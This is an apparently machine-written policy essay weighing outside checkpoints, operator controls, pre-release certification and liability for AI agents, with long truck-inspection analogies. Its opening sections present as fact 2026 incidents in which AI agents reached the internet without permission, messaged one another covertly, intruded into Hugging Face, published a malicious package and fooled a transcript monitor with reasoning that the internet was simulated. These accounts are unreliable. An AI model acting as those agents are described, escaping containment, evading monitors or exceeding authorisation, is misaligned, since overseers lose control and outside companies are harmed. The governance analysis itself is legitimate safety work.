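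In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs. OpenAI had earlier warning signs. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know that agents were also leaving messages for one another.

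Speed and convenience played some part, as the argument predicts. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the malicious package, with extra exercises in respecting limits. Staff found a version without the exercises much more usable, and the company released that one. Anthropic now calls omitting them a mistake. OpenAI tightened its infrastructure after the intrusion and said the new controls came "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026).

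### What an outside checkpoint could have seen

The intrusion at Hugging Face is the best evidence for outside checkpoints. The company's own systems flagged the intrusion, and its staff used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. But when Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it could not name the model or its operator. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. By then, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster. If the agents had carried an identifier that led to a contact at OpenAI, Hugging Face could have alerted OpenAI days earlier, and OpenAI could have stopped every copy at the source.

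These agents would probably not have presented an identifier. They used other people's credentials, and OpenAI had not meant them to reach the internet, so it had no reason to give them identifiers for use there. An identifier would have helped only if some system beyond the agents' control had attached it to all traffic leaving the test environment. The agents had already taken over part of the infrastructure between them and the internet.

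The package registry acted as an outside checkpoint when it automatically removed the malicious package, and it didn't need to know that an agent was involved. The removal did not stop the agent, which used credentials from one of the 15 affected systems to get into a security company's database. Other services had refused the agent before the upload, and it had kept looking until it found a way to register. Holding every new author's package until a check was complete might have prevented the harm, but it would also have delayed honest authors.

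AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. AISI was the operator, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks were an outside checkpoint, but AISI had permission to turn them off and did. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. Its general security monitoring eventually picked up unusual data transfers, and it stopped all the runs within an hour of that alert. AISI is a public body with no product to sell, yet it left much the same gap as the companies, so its independence from the developers did not make up for the lack of live monitoring.

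In a letter to Meta after these incidents, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Such rules would govern how a company prepares a test and what it reports afterwards, but they would not by themselves let anyone outside the company stop an agent during the test.

### What the case has to assume

Outside checkpoints can work only if agents can be identified, most of their traffic passes through a few points, and violations are visible there. The Hugging Face intrusion shows how identification can fail. Someone could also invent an identifier or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Digital signatures help against this, but most web requests are unsigned, so an unsigned request does not stand out as a truck without a number plate does. A website that refused all unsigned requests would turn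 away much harmless traffic.

Whether agents will pass through a few shared points depends partly on what they gain by doing so. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest attracting them to agent channels with simpler interfaces and higher usage limits. In early 2025 they warned that the opportunity might not last, because agents that learned to use websites designed for people would have less need of a separate channel. An agent that works in a customer's own browser already has little reason to use one. For agents on an operator's own hardware, Chan, Wei and colleagues rely instead on incident reports from the people and agents that deal with those agents, and these reports usually arrive after the harm has begun.

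Privacy also limits what a checkpoint can examine. Ansari notes that monitoring each request to a model intrudes on users far more than monitoring a training run does, and the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. A point that carries most of the traffic is attractive to a regulator because so much can be monitored there, which also makes it dangerous if misused.

The third condition may be the hardest to meet. Anthropic replayed its incidents through its own monitors, including one that reviews transcripts afterward. In the package case, this monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions because it accepted the agent's written reasoning that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. An outside checkpoint that reviews only actions might do better than an operator's monitor in a case like this.

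The agent that broke into an unrelated company's application produced the opposite result. The monitor caught that run only because the agent wrote about the harm it had caused, and it flagged none of the tool calls or their results. Another Anthropic tool, which checks each action before it runs, would have blocked 66% of the actions in the package case but only 7% in this one, possibly because the attack closely resembled an ordinary exercise.

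Breaking into a computer is legitimate if its owner has agreed to a test, and the traffic can look the same either way. In the shared company name case, the model recognised that its target was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A checkpoint that could tell the agent the attack was unauthorised might have stopped it without cutting it off, but the checkpoint's operator would first have had to ask the company whether it had agreed to be attacked.

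## The case for relying on operators, release decisions or liability instead

### Checks run by the operator

People who would leave the checks to operators argue that nobody else can tell a mistake from an unusual but correct instruction. The operator of a security-testing agent ought to know whether a company has agreed to have its computers attacked, while an outside inspector has to ask. In everyday work, the bicycle shop knows which suppliers it trusts, what it usually pays for brake pads and who may approve a new bank account number.

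Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, describes how a business could put that knowledge to use. It would write a "behavior contract" for each important decision its agent makes, with five parts:

b = (C, I, A, V, G)

C lists what must hold before the agent acts, including who is asking and what evidence the agent needs. I is the request or event that starts the task. A is the set of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining to act. V is the procedure for grading a run as pass, fail or indeterminate. G limits time, cost and tool calls and sets absolute prohibitions. The manager responsible for the decision approves the contract, and engineers link their tests and gateway rules to its numbered clauses.

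A contract for paying the shop's invoices might require the agent to compare the account number with the one in the supplier file. Song treats a failed lookup as missing evidence, never as a sign that nothing is wrong, so if the file won't open, the agent has to hold the payment or pass it to the owner.

In Song's method, the model only proposes actions, and a control point outside the model authorises them. The operator still runs this control point. If an action needs approval, the control point halts the agent before it acts and saves its progress. Engineers test beforehand that the halt works and that the agent behaves properly whether the action is approved or refused. Song also forbids an agent to get around a refusal by using another tool or another agent, a rule that a bank declining a transfer could not enforce.

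Operators also have a reason to avoid needless halts, because they lose the work the agent would have done. Song would have operators count the cases in which an agent stopped or asked for help even though it had the evidence and authority to continue, and keep that number within a limit. An outside inspector loses little from an unnecessary halt and so may order too many.

Singapore's government also starts with the operator. Its January 2026 framework gives organisations guidance on deploying agents responsibly, according to the digital ministry's release *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The first of the framework's four parts is assessing and bounding the risks, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). An update in May added case studies of organisations applying the guidance to multi-agent systems, agents from other companies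 and people's tendency to trust automated output too readily.

Neither source shows that operators' checks work. Song presents two illustrations and states that neither is a controlled experiment. Outsiders also have trouble finding out what checks exist, as Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, found when they examined 63 public documents about agents. The set consisted of 46 research papers and 17 other items, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. A single coder rated how clearly each document described a range of functions, including these eight:

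| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Record of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Handover to a person (escalation) | 7 | 43 | 10 | 3 |
| Pause or check before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
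| Way to undo or repair an effect | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Way for an affected person to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Three rows add up to 62 because the coder marked one document as not applicable. The only document with a clear route for challenges was about AI design in general, not agents.

Strict coding rules account for some of the low counts. Shi and DiFranzo rated a general promise of human oversight only "partial" unless the document specified when the review happened and which actions it covered, and they did not count retrying a failed task as repair. They chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample does not represent the field, and they report no ratings by a second coder. A research paper on what agents can do also has little reason to describe a complaints procedure. But the 17 other documents were no more detailed on these points. One clearly described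 a check before a consequential action, and none clearly described a way to repair the effects. The study measures what authors disclose, and operators may have controls they keep private.

An advocate of outside checkpoints would answer that a behavior contract mainly protects the business that writes it. A manager in the business approves it, while a supplier waiting for payment has no say. Shi and DiFranzo found clear effects on third parties in 30 documents, and hardly any of those people would know where to complain. In the 2026 testing incidents, operators had the fullest records but did not act quickly. Carriers maintain their own trucks, yet inspectors order about 450,000 vehicles off US roads each year, so carriers' own checks miss many serious faults, although the share they catch can't be worked out from this figure.

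An advocate of checkpoints can still accept that the operator knows more. An outside body could leave the contract to the operator and test whether the operator's halts work, by having an agent propose a forbidden action and checking whether the control point stops it.

### Decisions made before release

An agent can copy a customer database in seconds, and nobody can take the copies back. A capable agent may also interfere with the checks on it, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face intrusion. Some people therefore want the main decision made before release, when examiners can spend weeks on it.

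Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose certifying each agent before it starts work. They object that monitoring after deployment "intervenes only after harm", that human approval creates bottlenecks, and that an agent can ignore instructions in its prompt. The first objection does not apply to a gateway that blocks a tool call before it runs. Tuan and Sanyal present certification as a complement to such controls, and they do not argue that release decisions should replace outside checkpoints.

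Their method begins by defining the space in which the agent may operate, which they call its operational envelope:

ℰ = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Π is the set of permitted actions, Σ the subjects the agent may deal with, Φ the conditions that must always hold, Γ the regulations that apply and Λ the level of autonomy. In one example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a suspicious transaction or file a report, but may not approve a loan. It must never tell a customer that it has filed a report about them. A run complies only if every step stays inside the envelope.

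Software then generates test scenarios from a structured description of the industry and its regulations. For each regulation, it creates at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. For a threshold, such as the $10,000 at which US banks must report cash transactions, it adds cases just above and just below. The version of the agent that was tested then receives a certificate with a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected.

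Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, alongside the bank's normal process. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The simulation tests then exposed the cause, a faulty rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Fixing the rule once before release is far better than trying to stop each mistaken approval at a checkpoint, where the customer's name might look ordinary.

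Their larger trial is less reassuring. It compared 1,800 generated scenarios for banking, insurance, healthcare and financial technology with 125 regulatory requirements. Scenarios from the structured method covered less than half of the requirements (48.3%), against 33.1% for a common method based on invented users. The structured method's lead over simply asking a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The trial also measured only the quality of the tests, so it does not show that certified agents cause less harm.

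Repeated trials also matter, because an agent may handle the same case differently each time. Song counts a case as passed only if the agent succeeds in all of k independent trials. An agent with a 95% chance of handling a forged invoice correctly has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing ten trials in a row.

A certificate restrains an agent only if somebody stops uncertified agents from running. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, classifies AI in banking and insurance as high-risk, and companies have until September 2027 to comply. Tuan and Sanyal read it as requiring verification before deployment. Under a full licensing system, a regulator would have to approve each model or agent before deployment, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves prescription drugs. Weil (2025) makes this comparison in *The Case for AI Liability* while arguing against such licensing. The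 federal testing standards that Senator Blunt Rochester called for after the 2026 incidents could supply the tests for such a system.

A pause would hold back every model beyond some level of capability until its developers could show that it was safe. Weil (2024), who opposes approval systems, provides one of the best arguments for a pause in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Weil contends that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, and that no rule short of a global ban on developing models above some threshold could ensure safety. Weil concludes that developers should bear the financial risk. Someone who expects the first serious failure to be catastrophic could use the same premise to support the ban, since compensation would come too late.

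Supporters of outside checkpoints can reply that much of an agent's risk arises after release. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the European Union's AI Act on this ground, since the Act classifies systems by their intended use and models mainly by the computing power behind them. Risks often emerge when an operator uses an agent in a new setting or gives it new ways to act. If the bicycle shop's agent could only read the stock list, a mistake would do far less harm than if an agent running the same model could pay invoices.

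Certifying each operator's agent separately would account for that difference, but the certification would have to be repeated indefinitely. Song observes that most changes in an agent's behavior originate outside the team that runs it, as when a provider retires a model version or another system changes its data format. A certificate issued before such a change is weak evidence about the agent afterward, just as brakes that were sound when a truck was built may since have worn out.

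A further problem with release decisions is that they depend on tests, and the agents in the 2026 incidents did their damage during tests. A release gate alone would not have protected the companies the agents attacked, but a pause on developing such models might have. Checkpoints are harder to defend for openly available models. Once a developer publishes one, nobody can stop every copy, so the decision to publish may matter more than any later check.

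### Liability and insurance

Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, would make lawsuits the main control on AI. Liability makes a company pay for the harm its AI causes other people, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm.

Weil argues that both detailed rules and approval systems require officials to decide in advance how dangerous AI is, even though experts disagree widely about this. Courts can instead wait for an actual injury. Weil does not discuss checkpoints for running agents, but the argument extends to them because an inspector also needs a rule about which risks justify a halt.

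Under a negligence rule, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and Weil expects courts to ask only whether it followed established safety practices. Strict liability makes the company pay however careful it was, so it gains from finding better precautions that no regulator has thought of. The delay before a judgment matters less than it may seem, because Weil argues that companies change their conduct when they expect to have to pay, and legislation can create that expectation before the first case reaches court.

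Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to fill a gap in liability law that agents create. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals identities through fraudulent emails and hides what it has done. Even a careful user might not prevent or detect this. To hold the developer liable, the victims would have to prove that it had neglected a specific precaution, which may be impossible. The bill would instead make the developer liable if the victims showed that the agent's conduct would be legally wrongful if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model had intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

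Very large disasters pose a different problem, because no company could pay for them. Weil's answer is to charge for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In one example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of:

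0.002 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $2,000,000,000

Each victim would receive a further $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times the ordinary award. Weil acknowledges that courts resist such high multiples and that current doctrine normally requires malice or recklessness. Estimating the 0.2% would also be very hard, although a jury, unlike a regulator deciding beforehand, would have one failure to study.

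Compulsory insurance would make developers start paying before any accident. Weil proposes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a developer that could neither buy a policy nor show enough capital of its own could not deploy the model. In effect, the insurer would make the release decision, and Weil accepts that this is a hybrid of liability and prior regulation. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticise that report for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause, and warn that insurance probably will not work without liability. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise links the extent of insurers' control to how much the law makes companies liable for.

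Other liability scholars are less sure about strict liability. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that it could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if the added safety is worth less than the steep rise in what they pay to insure against injury. Insurers also disagree about whether to cover AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that some already sell AI-specific liability cover, while *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites a report that Berkshire Hathaway and Chubb had won approval to drop AI coverage. If most insurers withdrew, compulsory insurance would block many deployments regardless of their risk.

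Liability also requires evidence about what agents do. Hugging Face could not name the operator behind the intrusion into its systems until OpenAI came forward, and nobody can sue an unknown operator. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) points out that an insurance contract has to connect an agent's observed behavior and its setting to expected losses. *Acting with AI* adds that insurance can make companies careless unless liability depends on, among other things, verifying that agents keep within their constraints. Agent identifiers and checkpoint inspection records could supply some of this information, although an operator's own logs might do so too if courts and insurers could trust them.

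Weil also concedes that lawsuits work badly across borders, do not cover some harms such as election interference, and give too little incentive to prevent catastrophes that no smaller accident precedes. Liability is easier to apply to truck crashes, which leave an identifiable vehicle and usually an identifiable carrier. Governments still inspect trucks, even though carriers face lawsuits and buy insurance. Judging whether inspection adds much safety beyond liability requires crash records.

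### Privacy, competition and the open web

Many objections to outside checkpoints concern the identification they would rely on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil-liberties group, opposes parts of the Web Bot Auth work, which would let agents sign their requests to websites. EFF (2026) accepts that aggressive bots can overload sites, but objects that a site able to identify every bot could block "competitors, dissidents, or anyone who hasn't paid" along with harmful bots.

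The bicycle shop could run into this at the second step of its purchasing task, when its agent compares prices on three suppliers' websites. A supplier with high prices might not want them compared. If it could reliably identify the agent, it could turn it away or demand a fee that a large retailer could afford but the shop could not, even though the agent had broken no rule. EFF warns that if sites admitted only bots on an approved list, researchers, archivists and new companies without the money for access would lose out.

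Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, explain that a New York bill, the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, defines a crawler broadly enough to include AI agents. A crawler that visits a covered news site would have to disclose its identity, the company behind it and every use its operator might make of the content. An operator that failed to disclose this and harmed the site could face penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. News organisations could also subpoena internet providers to identify a suspected violator, without first filing a lawsuit. The legislature passed the bill in June 2026, but the governor had not signed it by mid-October. A broader federal bill, H.R. 9915, is before the House of Representatives.

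In August, a group of 18 civil-society organisations urged the governor to veto the bill. According to EFF, their letter describes how The Markup, a non-profit news site, investigated whether Amazon favoured its own brands. Its crawlers presented themselves as ordinary Firefox browsers to see what customers see, because a company that knew it was under investigation could have shown them something else. The Internet Archive (2026), which preserves old web pages, fears that the bill would stop useful bots along with abusive ones. NetChoice, an industry group, makes a similar complaint on behalf of price comparison, search indexing and security scanning. The bill shows how a duty to identify agents could spread to harmless uses, although it would not create a power to halt them.

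Engineers are working on ways to control bots without identifying them. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system that lets a website separate wanted from unwanted bots and limit how often they visit, without tying a request to a particular sender. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has proposed anonymous credentials for the web and is working with Cloudflare and other browser makers to keep the web "anonymous by default" (*Keeping the web open and private in the bot era*, 2026).

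With anonymous credentials, an inspector could refuse a request or slow down a busy agent, but could not warn the operator, add a violation to its record or halt its other agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary hold operators' identities, an option between anonymity and open identification. This would protect journalists only if the rules for releasing an identity were strict, and the New York subpoena power shows how loose a legislature might make them.

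An advocate of checkpoints could also give up on universal checks. Roadside truck inspectors examine commercial vehicles and leave ordinary motorists alone. Similarly, agents could read public web pages anonymously but would have to identify themselves to make a payment or publish software. Banks already know who holds an account, so a check there would take little further privacy from the shop. Under this compromise, however, an agent gathering personal details from public pages would escape the checks.

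The threat to competition depends more on who runs the checkpoint. A supplier that blocks price comparisons has a commercial interest in doing so, and a large technology company that checks other firms' agents may sell agents itself. A state truck inspector does not compete with the carriers and works from published criteria. Having a public body inspect agents would reduce the commercial conflict, but it would also give the government more information about people's online activity.

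### Factual questions that divide the views

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much privacy to give up for safety. Much of the rest depends on facts that researchers could establish:

- How often do operators detect and stop their own agents' violations before anyone outside suffers harm? The more often they do, the less an outside checkpoint can add.
- How much of the harm that agents cause in use could tests have revealed before release? A high share favours certification and licensing, while frequent changes after release favour continuing checks.
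- How often can someone at a bank, website or other shared point recognise a harmful action in time, with only the information available there? Outside checkpoints depend on this more than any of the alternatives do.
- Can injured people usually find the responsible operator or developer, and can that company pay? If not, liability loses much of its force.
- Can a checkpoint stop harmful agents without identifying the harmless ones? If it can, the objections about privacy and the open web become much weaker.

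## What should count as grounds for a halt

Whoever runs an outside checkpoint needs rules for when to stop an agent. Truck inspectors use the North American Standard Out-of-Service Criteria, a handbook of such rules that CVSA revises every year. Some criteria rest on measurements that any trained inspector can repeat. Others depend on paperwork or an inspector's judgement, and states have enforced one of these very unevenly. These differences help in judging which rules could work for AI agents.

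### How CVSA writes its criteria

CVSA is a non-profit organisation made up largely of the agencies that inspect trucks. According to CVSA, its Class I members are state, provincial and territorial bodies such as highway patrols and transport departments. Local police departments form a second class, and trucking companies, suppliers and trade associations can join as associates.

Committees prepare the changes. In April 2025 the committee for driver criteria had 19 voting members, according to CVSA's *Driver-Traffic Enforcement Committee*. Fifteen came from state or provincial agencies, one from a city police department and three from industry, including the trucking company Western Express. Industry therefore helps draft the changes, but Class I members normally make the final decision.

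CVSA (2024) told its Class I members in a letter that a change to the out-of-service criteria needs the support of a majority of them. That means at least 36 of the 70 must vote for it, so an agency that doesn't vote makes a change harder to pass. In 2024, 51 agencies voted and approved 15 changes. CVSA circulated the proposals in late September, ratified them two weeks later and put them into effect the following April. In 2025, 51 agencies also voted and approved 17 changes, according to FreightWaves' *CVSA Approves 17 Changes to 2026 Out-of-Service Criteria*.

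FMCSA noted in the Federal Register (2025) that the criteria are "not regulations". Federal law lets inspectors stop a vehicle that is likely to cause an accident, and the criteria specify which defects are bad enough to justify a stop. Federal regulations adopt the criteria directly only for certain radioactive shipments. For other trucks, the criteria gain legal force mainly through the states. California wrote the 2026 edition into its regulations that June, under a procedure for changes "without regulatory effect" (California Office of Administrative Law, *Notice of Approval of Changes Without Regulatory Effect*, 2026). Yearly edits by CVSA, a private body, can therefore become state law with little further review, and anyone who wants the full current text has to buy it from CVSA.

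### What makes the brake rule usable

The rule that stops a truck when at least 20% of its brakes are defective works only because the handbook also defines a defective brake in detail. CVSA's *North American Standard Out-of-Service Criteria* (2004), an old edition, counts some defects that an inspector can see, such as a missing spring, and others that an inspector can hear, such as air leaking from a brake chamber.

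To find a poorly adjusted brake, an inspector has to measure it. Air pressure applies an air brake by pushing a rod out of a chamber, and if the rod has to travel too far, the brake loses its force. The inspector blocks the wheels, releases the parking brakes, brings the air pressure to between 90 and 100 pounds per square inch and turns off the engine. The inspector then marks the rods, has the brakes fully applied and measures how far each rod has moved. CVSA also describes this procedure for carriers.

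For one kind of chamber, known as Type 30, the 2004 limit is 2 inches. A rod that moves 2¼ inches or more counts as one defective brake. Two rods that exceed the limit by less than ¼ inch also count as one, so each of them is in effect half a defect. Suppose a truck with ten brakes has one rod at 2¼ inches and another at 2⅛ inches:

1 + ½ = 1.5 defective brakes, or 15%

The truck may finish its trip. If a third rod also measures 2⅛ inches, the inspector has to stop it:

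1 + ½ + ½ = 2 defective brakes, or 20%

The position of the brake matters too. An inspector explains in Heavy Duty Trucking that a single inoperative brake on the steering axle is enough to stop a truck. According to CCJ's *How well do you know the 20% rule for brake violations?*, faults that affect the whole vehicle, such as parking brakes that don't work, also stop it, regardless of how many brakes are defective.

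The 20% rule doesn't directly measure how well the truck can stop. A performance-based brake tester comes closer, because it measures the force at each wheel:

braking efficiency = total brake force ÷ total vehicle weight

The brakes must produce force equal to at least 43.5% of the truck's weight, which is 34,800 pounds for an 80,000-pound truck. This test needs a special machine, whereas an inspector can apply the 20% rule at any safe spot with simple tools, and a mechanic can repeat the measurement. The 20% rule also accounts for many brake-related stops. CDLLife's *More than 4,000 commercial vehicles inspected during surprise CVSA brake blitz* (2026) reports that on a surprise inspection day in April 2026, inspectors stopped 574 of 4,021 vehicles for their brakes, and 313 vehicles met the 20% rule.

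CVSA sometimes drops a criterion because inspectors can't apply it reliably. Until April 2025, they could stop a truck for an air hose crimped badly enough to restrict the flow. CVSA removed this criterion because inspectors at the roadside could rarely tell how bad the restriction was. A crimped hose is still an ordinary violation. In 2026, CVSA removed a criterion on wheel hubs because enforcement had been inconsistent (CVSA, 2026).

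CVSA also changes its grounds for halting a truck when equipment changes or someone finds an unexpected problem. One rule on air pressure dated from when trucks had a single air circuit. Brake manufacturers pointed out that newer trucks have two circuits and can lose pressure in one without losing protection, so CVSA now requires pressure to be low in both before inspectors halt a truck. It added another ground after someone found a clearly marked fuel line in a truck's air-brake system.

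### Missing medical certificates

Commercial drivers need a medical examiner's certificate that they are fit to drive. Before April 2025, the criteria were stricter about missing certificates for bus drivers than for truck drivers. CVSA then applied one rule to both, reasoning that the criteria are meant for imminent hazards and that driving either vehicle without a certificate is an imminent hazard on the first offence.

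At the 2026 Roadcheck, missing certification was the most common reason for ordering a driver off the road, with 1,072 violations, or 27% of the driver total. Overdrive's *Brakes, tires, no medical card among top Roadcheck violations* connects this to the 2025 change. It also reports that violations nationwide rose to nearly 80,000 in 2025, from about 66,000 in each of the previous two years.

The new criterion doesn't fully explain the Roadcheck result, because it changed before both the 2025 and 2026 events. Between them, medical certificate violations rose from 18% to 28% of driver out-of-service violations in the United States (Lockridge, 2026, *Medical Cards, English Proficiency Reshape Roadcheck Violations*). Part of the rise in share comes from a fall in violations of the limits on driving hours. Lockridge also suggests that a new electronic system, which medical examiners now use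 to send their results to state licensing agencies, may have contributed. Two states had not yet adopted it, and FMCSA temporarily let drivers use a paper certificate for up to 60 days after the examination.

Some of the drivers inspectors stopped may therefore have passed the examination but lacked an up-to-date record. A missing certificate is easier to confirm than a badly adjusted brake, but it is weaker evidence of immediate danger, because a healthy driver may lack one and a driver who has fallen ill since the examination may still hold one.

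### English proficiency and uneven enforcement

Since the 1930s, the United States has required commercial drivers to read and speak enough English to talk with the public, understand road signs, answer officials' questions and fill in records. The rule on whether a driver who fails must stop driving has changed several times. CVSA made poor English grounds for placing a driver out of service in 2005 and removed it in 2015, according to *FMCSA Proposes to Codify English Language Proficiency as an Out-of-Service Violation* (Wiseman, 2026). In 2016, FMCSA told inspectors to record the violation but let the driver continue.

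President Trump signed an executive order on 28 April 2025 calling for stricter enforcement. Three days later, CVSA's board voted to restore the ground, effective 25 June. The board used an emergency bylaw to skip the members' vote and meet the order's 60-day deadline (CVSA, 2025).

Inspectors test a driver's English with an interview and questions about road signs. FMCSA published its instructions for the test with parts of both sections blacked out, saying that disclosure could help people evade the law. Overdrive's *FMCSA shouldn't redact ELP enforcement policy* (2025) reports that CVSA's director, Collin Mooney, asked for the full version because carriers need to know what standard their drivers must meet. Mooney accepted that agencies may keep the time and place of an enforcement drive secret. A carrier that disputes a brake measurement can measure the rod again, but it has much less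 evidence to use in disputing a failed English test if the standard is unpublished.

Enforcement varied widely between states. FreightWaves reports that California recorded 8 English violations in 176,074 inspections from May to September 2025, or about one in 22,000. FMCSA's *Notice of Proposed Determination of Nonconformity* (2025) counts one violation in 69,268 California inspections over about eight weeks that summer. Drivers with a recorded violation did not always have to stop. Federal inspectors recorded 6,455 English violations through October but put only 1,816 drivers out of service, partly because of exemptions near the Mexican border.

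California's figure barely measures how well its truck drivers speak English. The California Highway Patrol told officers in its manual that the state had not adopted the federal requirement and that they should not enforce it, according to FMCSA's *Notice of Final Determination of Nonconformity* (2025). The state argued that it checked drivers' English when it licensed them. It also said that it was still using the 2024 edition of CVSA's criteria, which did not include English, and would adopt a newer edition in its next annual review.

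FMCSA replied that other states had cited 474 drivers with California licences for poor English in just over three months, and that California's licensing tests don't cover drivers licensed elsewhere who pass through. The federal government withheld $40 million in funding, and California began enforcing the rule in January 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026).

Federal officials say the rule saves lives. FMCSA has linked the earlier, more lenient policy to fatal crashes in Florida and Colorado, where investigators concluded that the drivers could not read English warning signs or communicate with officers. California responded that holders of its commercial licences were involved in fatal crashes at a rate 39.4% below the national average. FMCSA called this irrelevant because the dispute was about whether California enforced the rule.

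Neither argument shows how much the rule improves safety. A few cases cannot show how often poor English causes crashes, and California's rate covers all its licence holders, most of whom may speak English well. It would be more useful to compare the crash rates of drivers who pass the test with those of drivers who fail it but have similar routes and experience.

In August 2026 the agency proposed to make the ground part of federal regulations, in FMCSA's *English Language Proficiency; Out of Service Criteria* (2026). States that take federal inspection grants would then have to enforce it even if CVSA removed it again. Inspectors have already narrowed the exemption near the border, which FMCSA expects to put another 9,000 drivers a year out of service. According to Overdrive's *Codifying ELP rule could put 9K more drivers OOS* (2026), the agency assumes that each stop costs $800 a day and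 that it takes two days to find a replacement driver and deliver the freight:

9,000 × 2 × $800 = $14.4 million a year

### A test for rules about agents

Organisations have many rules for their agents, and only some of them suit an automatic check while the agent is working. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a way to sort them. It starts by rewriting each rule in a standard form:

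κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Suppose the bicycle shop requires a person to approve any payment above €5,000, a threshold Koch also uses as an example. The agent is a, the kind of action is x, here a bank transfer, and the protected resource is r, the shop's money. The condition φ is that somebody has approved the payment if it exceeds €5,000. The decision δ is to allow the payment or hold it. The evidence ε could be a signed approval with a time and a name, and the person responsible for the rule is o.

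Koch considers a rule a strong candidate for enforcement during a task only if it meets four conditions:

- Someone can observe the event before it takes effect.
- The rule is definite enough to give a clear answer.
- The interruption is tolerable.
- Reviewing the action afterwards would be too late.

The 20% brake rule meets all four conditions. An inspector can measure the brakes before they fail, the count gives a clear result, a parked truck can wait for a mechanic, and an investigation after a crash comes too late. The English-proficiency rule is weaker on the second condition, a clear result, because an interview leaves room for judgement.

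Koch has not tested the method in practice and presents the conditions as rules of thumb. Koch also intends them for an organisation that controls its own agents, so a rule that meets the first condition at the operator's gateway may fail it at a bank or website.

### Six possible grounds

The table applies Koch's four conditions to six possible grounds for a halt at an outside checkpoint. Koch rates payment approval as highly enforceable, limits on access as high to medium, and fairness in ranking suppliers as low. The other judgements are inferences from the conditions.

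| Ground | Visible beforehand? | Definite rule? | Tolerable interruption? | Would later review be too late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No valid agent identifier | Yes, where agents have to identify themselves | Yes | Usually | Often, because nobody can trace the operator |
| Action beyond granted permission | If the checkpoint has the permission | If the operator wrote it precisely | Usually | Depends on the action |
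| Revoked model version | If the checkpoint can verify the version | Yes | At a safe point in the task | If the fault is dangerous |
| Missing approval for a payment | Yes | Yes | Usually | Often |
| Deception of a user | Rarely | No | Depends on the task | Often |
| Discriminatory decisions | Rarely in a single case | No | Depends on the task | Sometimes |

A missing payment approval is the clearest ground for a halt. A bank can check for the approval before it sends the money, and most suppliers can wait a few hours. If approval is required above €5,000, the rule would need to prevent an agent from splitting a €6,000 purchase into two payments of €3,000. The brake rule for trucks offers a model because it adds up defects that would not individually stop a truck. A bank could similarly add up all payments to the same supplier within a week and ask for approval once the total exceeds €5,000.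 The bank would still have to trust that the person who approved the payments had looked at them.

Exceeding a granted permission also passes if the permission is precise and the checkpoint has a copy. The shop might authorise its agent to buy only bicycle parts, only from suppliers it has on file, and for no more than €1,000 an order. A marketplace that had a copy of those limits could refuse a €4,000 order without deciding whether the order was sensible. If the shop had just told the agent to "keep the shelves stocked", the marketplace would have to guess what the shop meant. Koch adds that such limits are much easier to enforce if the operator gives the agent only the tools and access it needs.

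A missing or invalid identifier is easy to check for, but it is grounds for a halt only where agents must carry one. Most web requests are still unsigned, so halting an agent for this reason makes little sense during ordinary browsing. It makes more sense when an agent publishes software or opens a payment account, because someone may later need to find the operator. Even then, it would normally be enough to refuse that one action rather than halt the agent.

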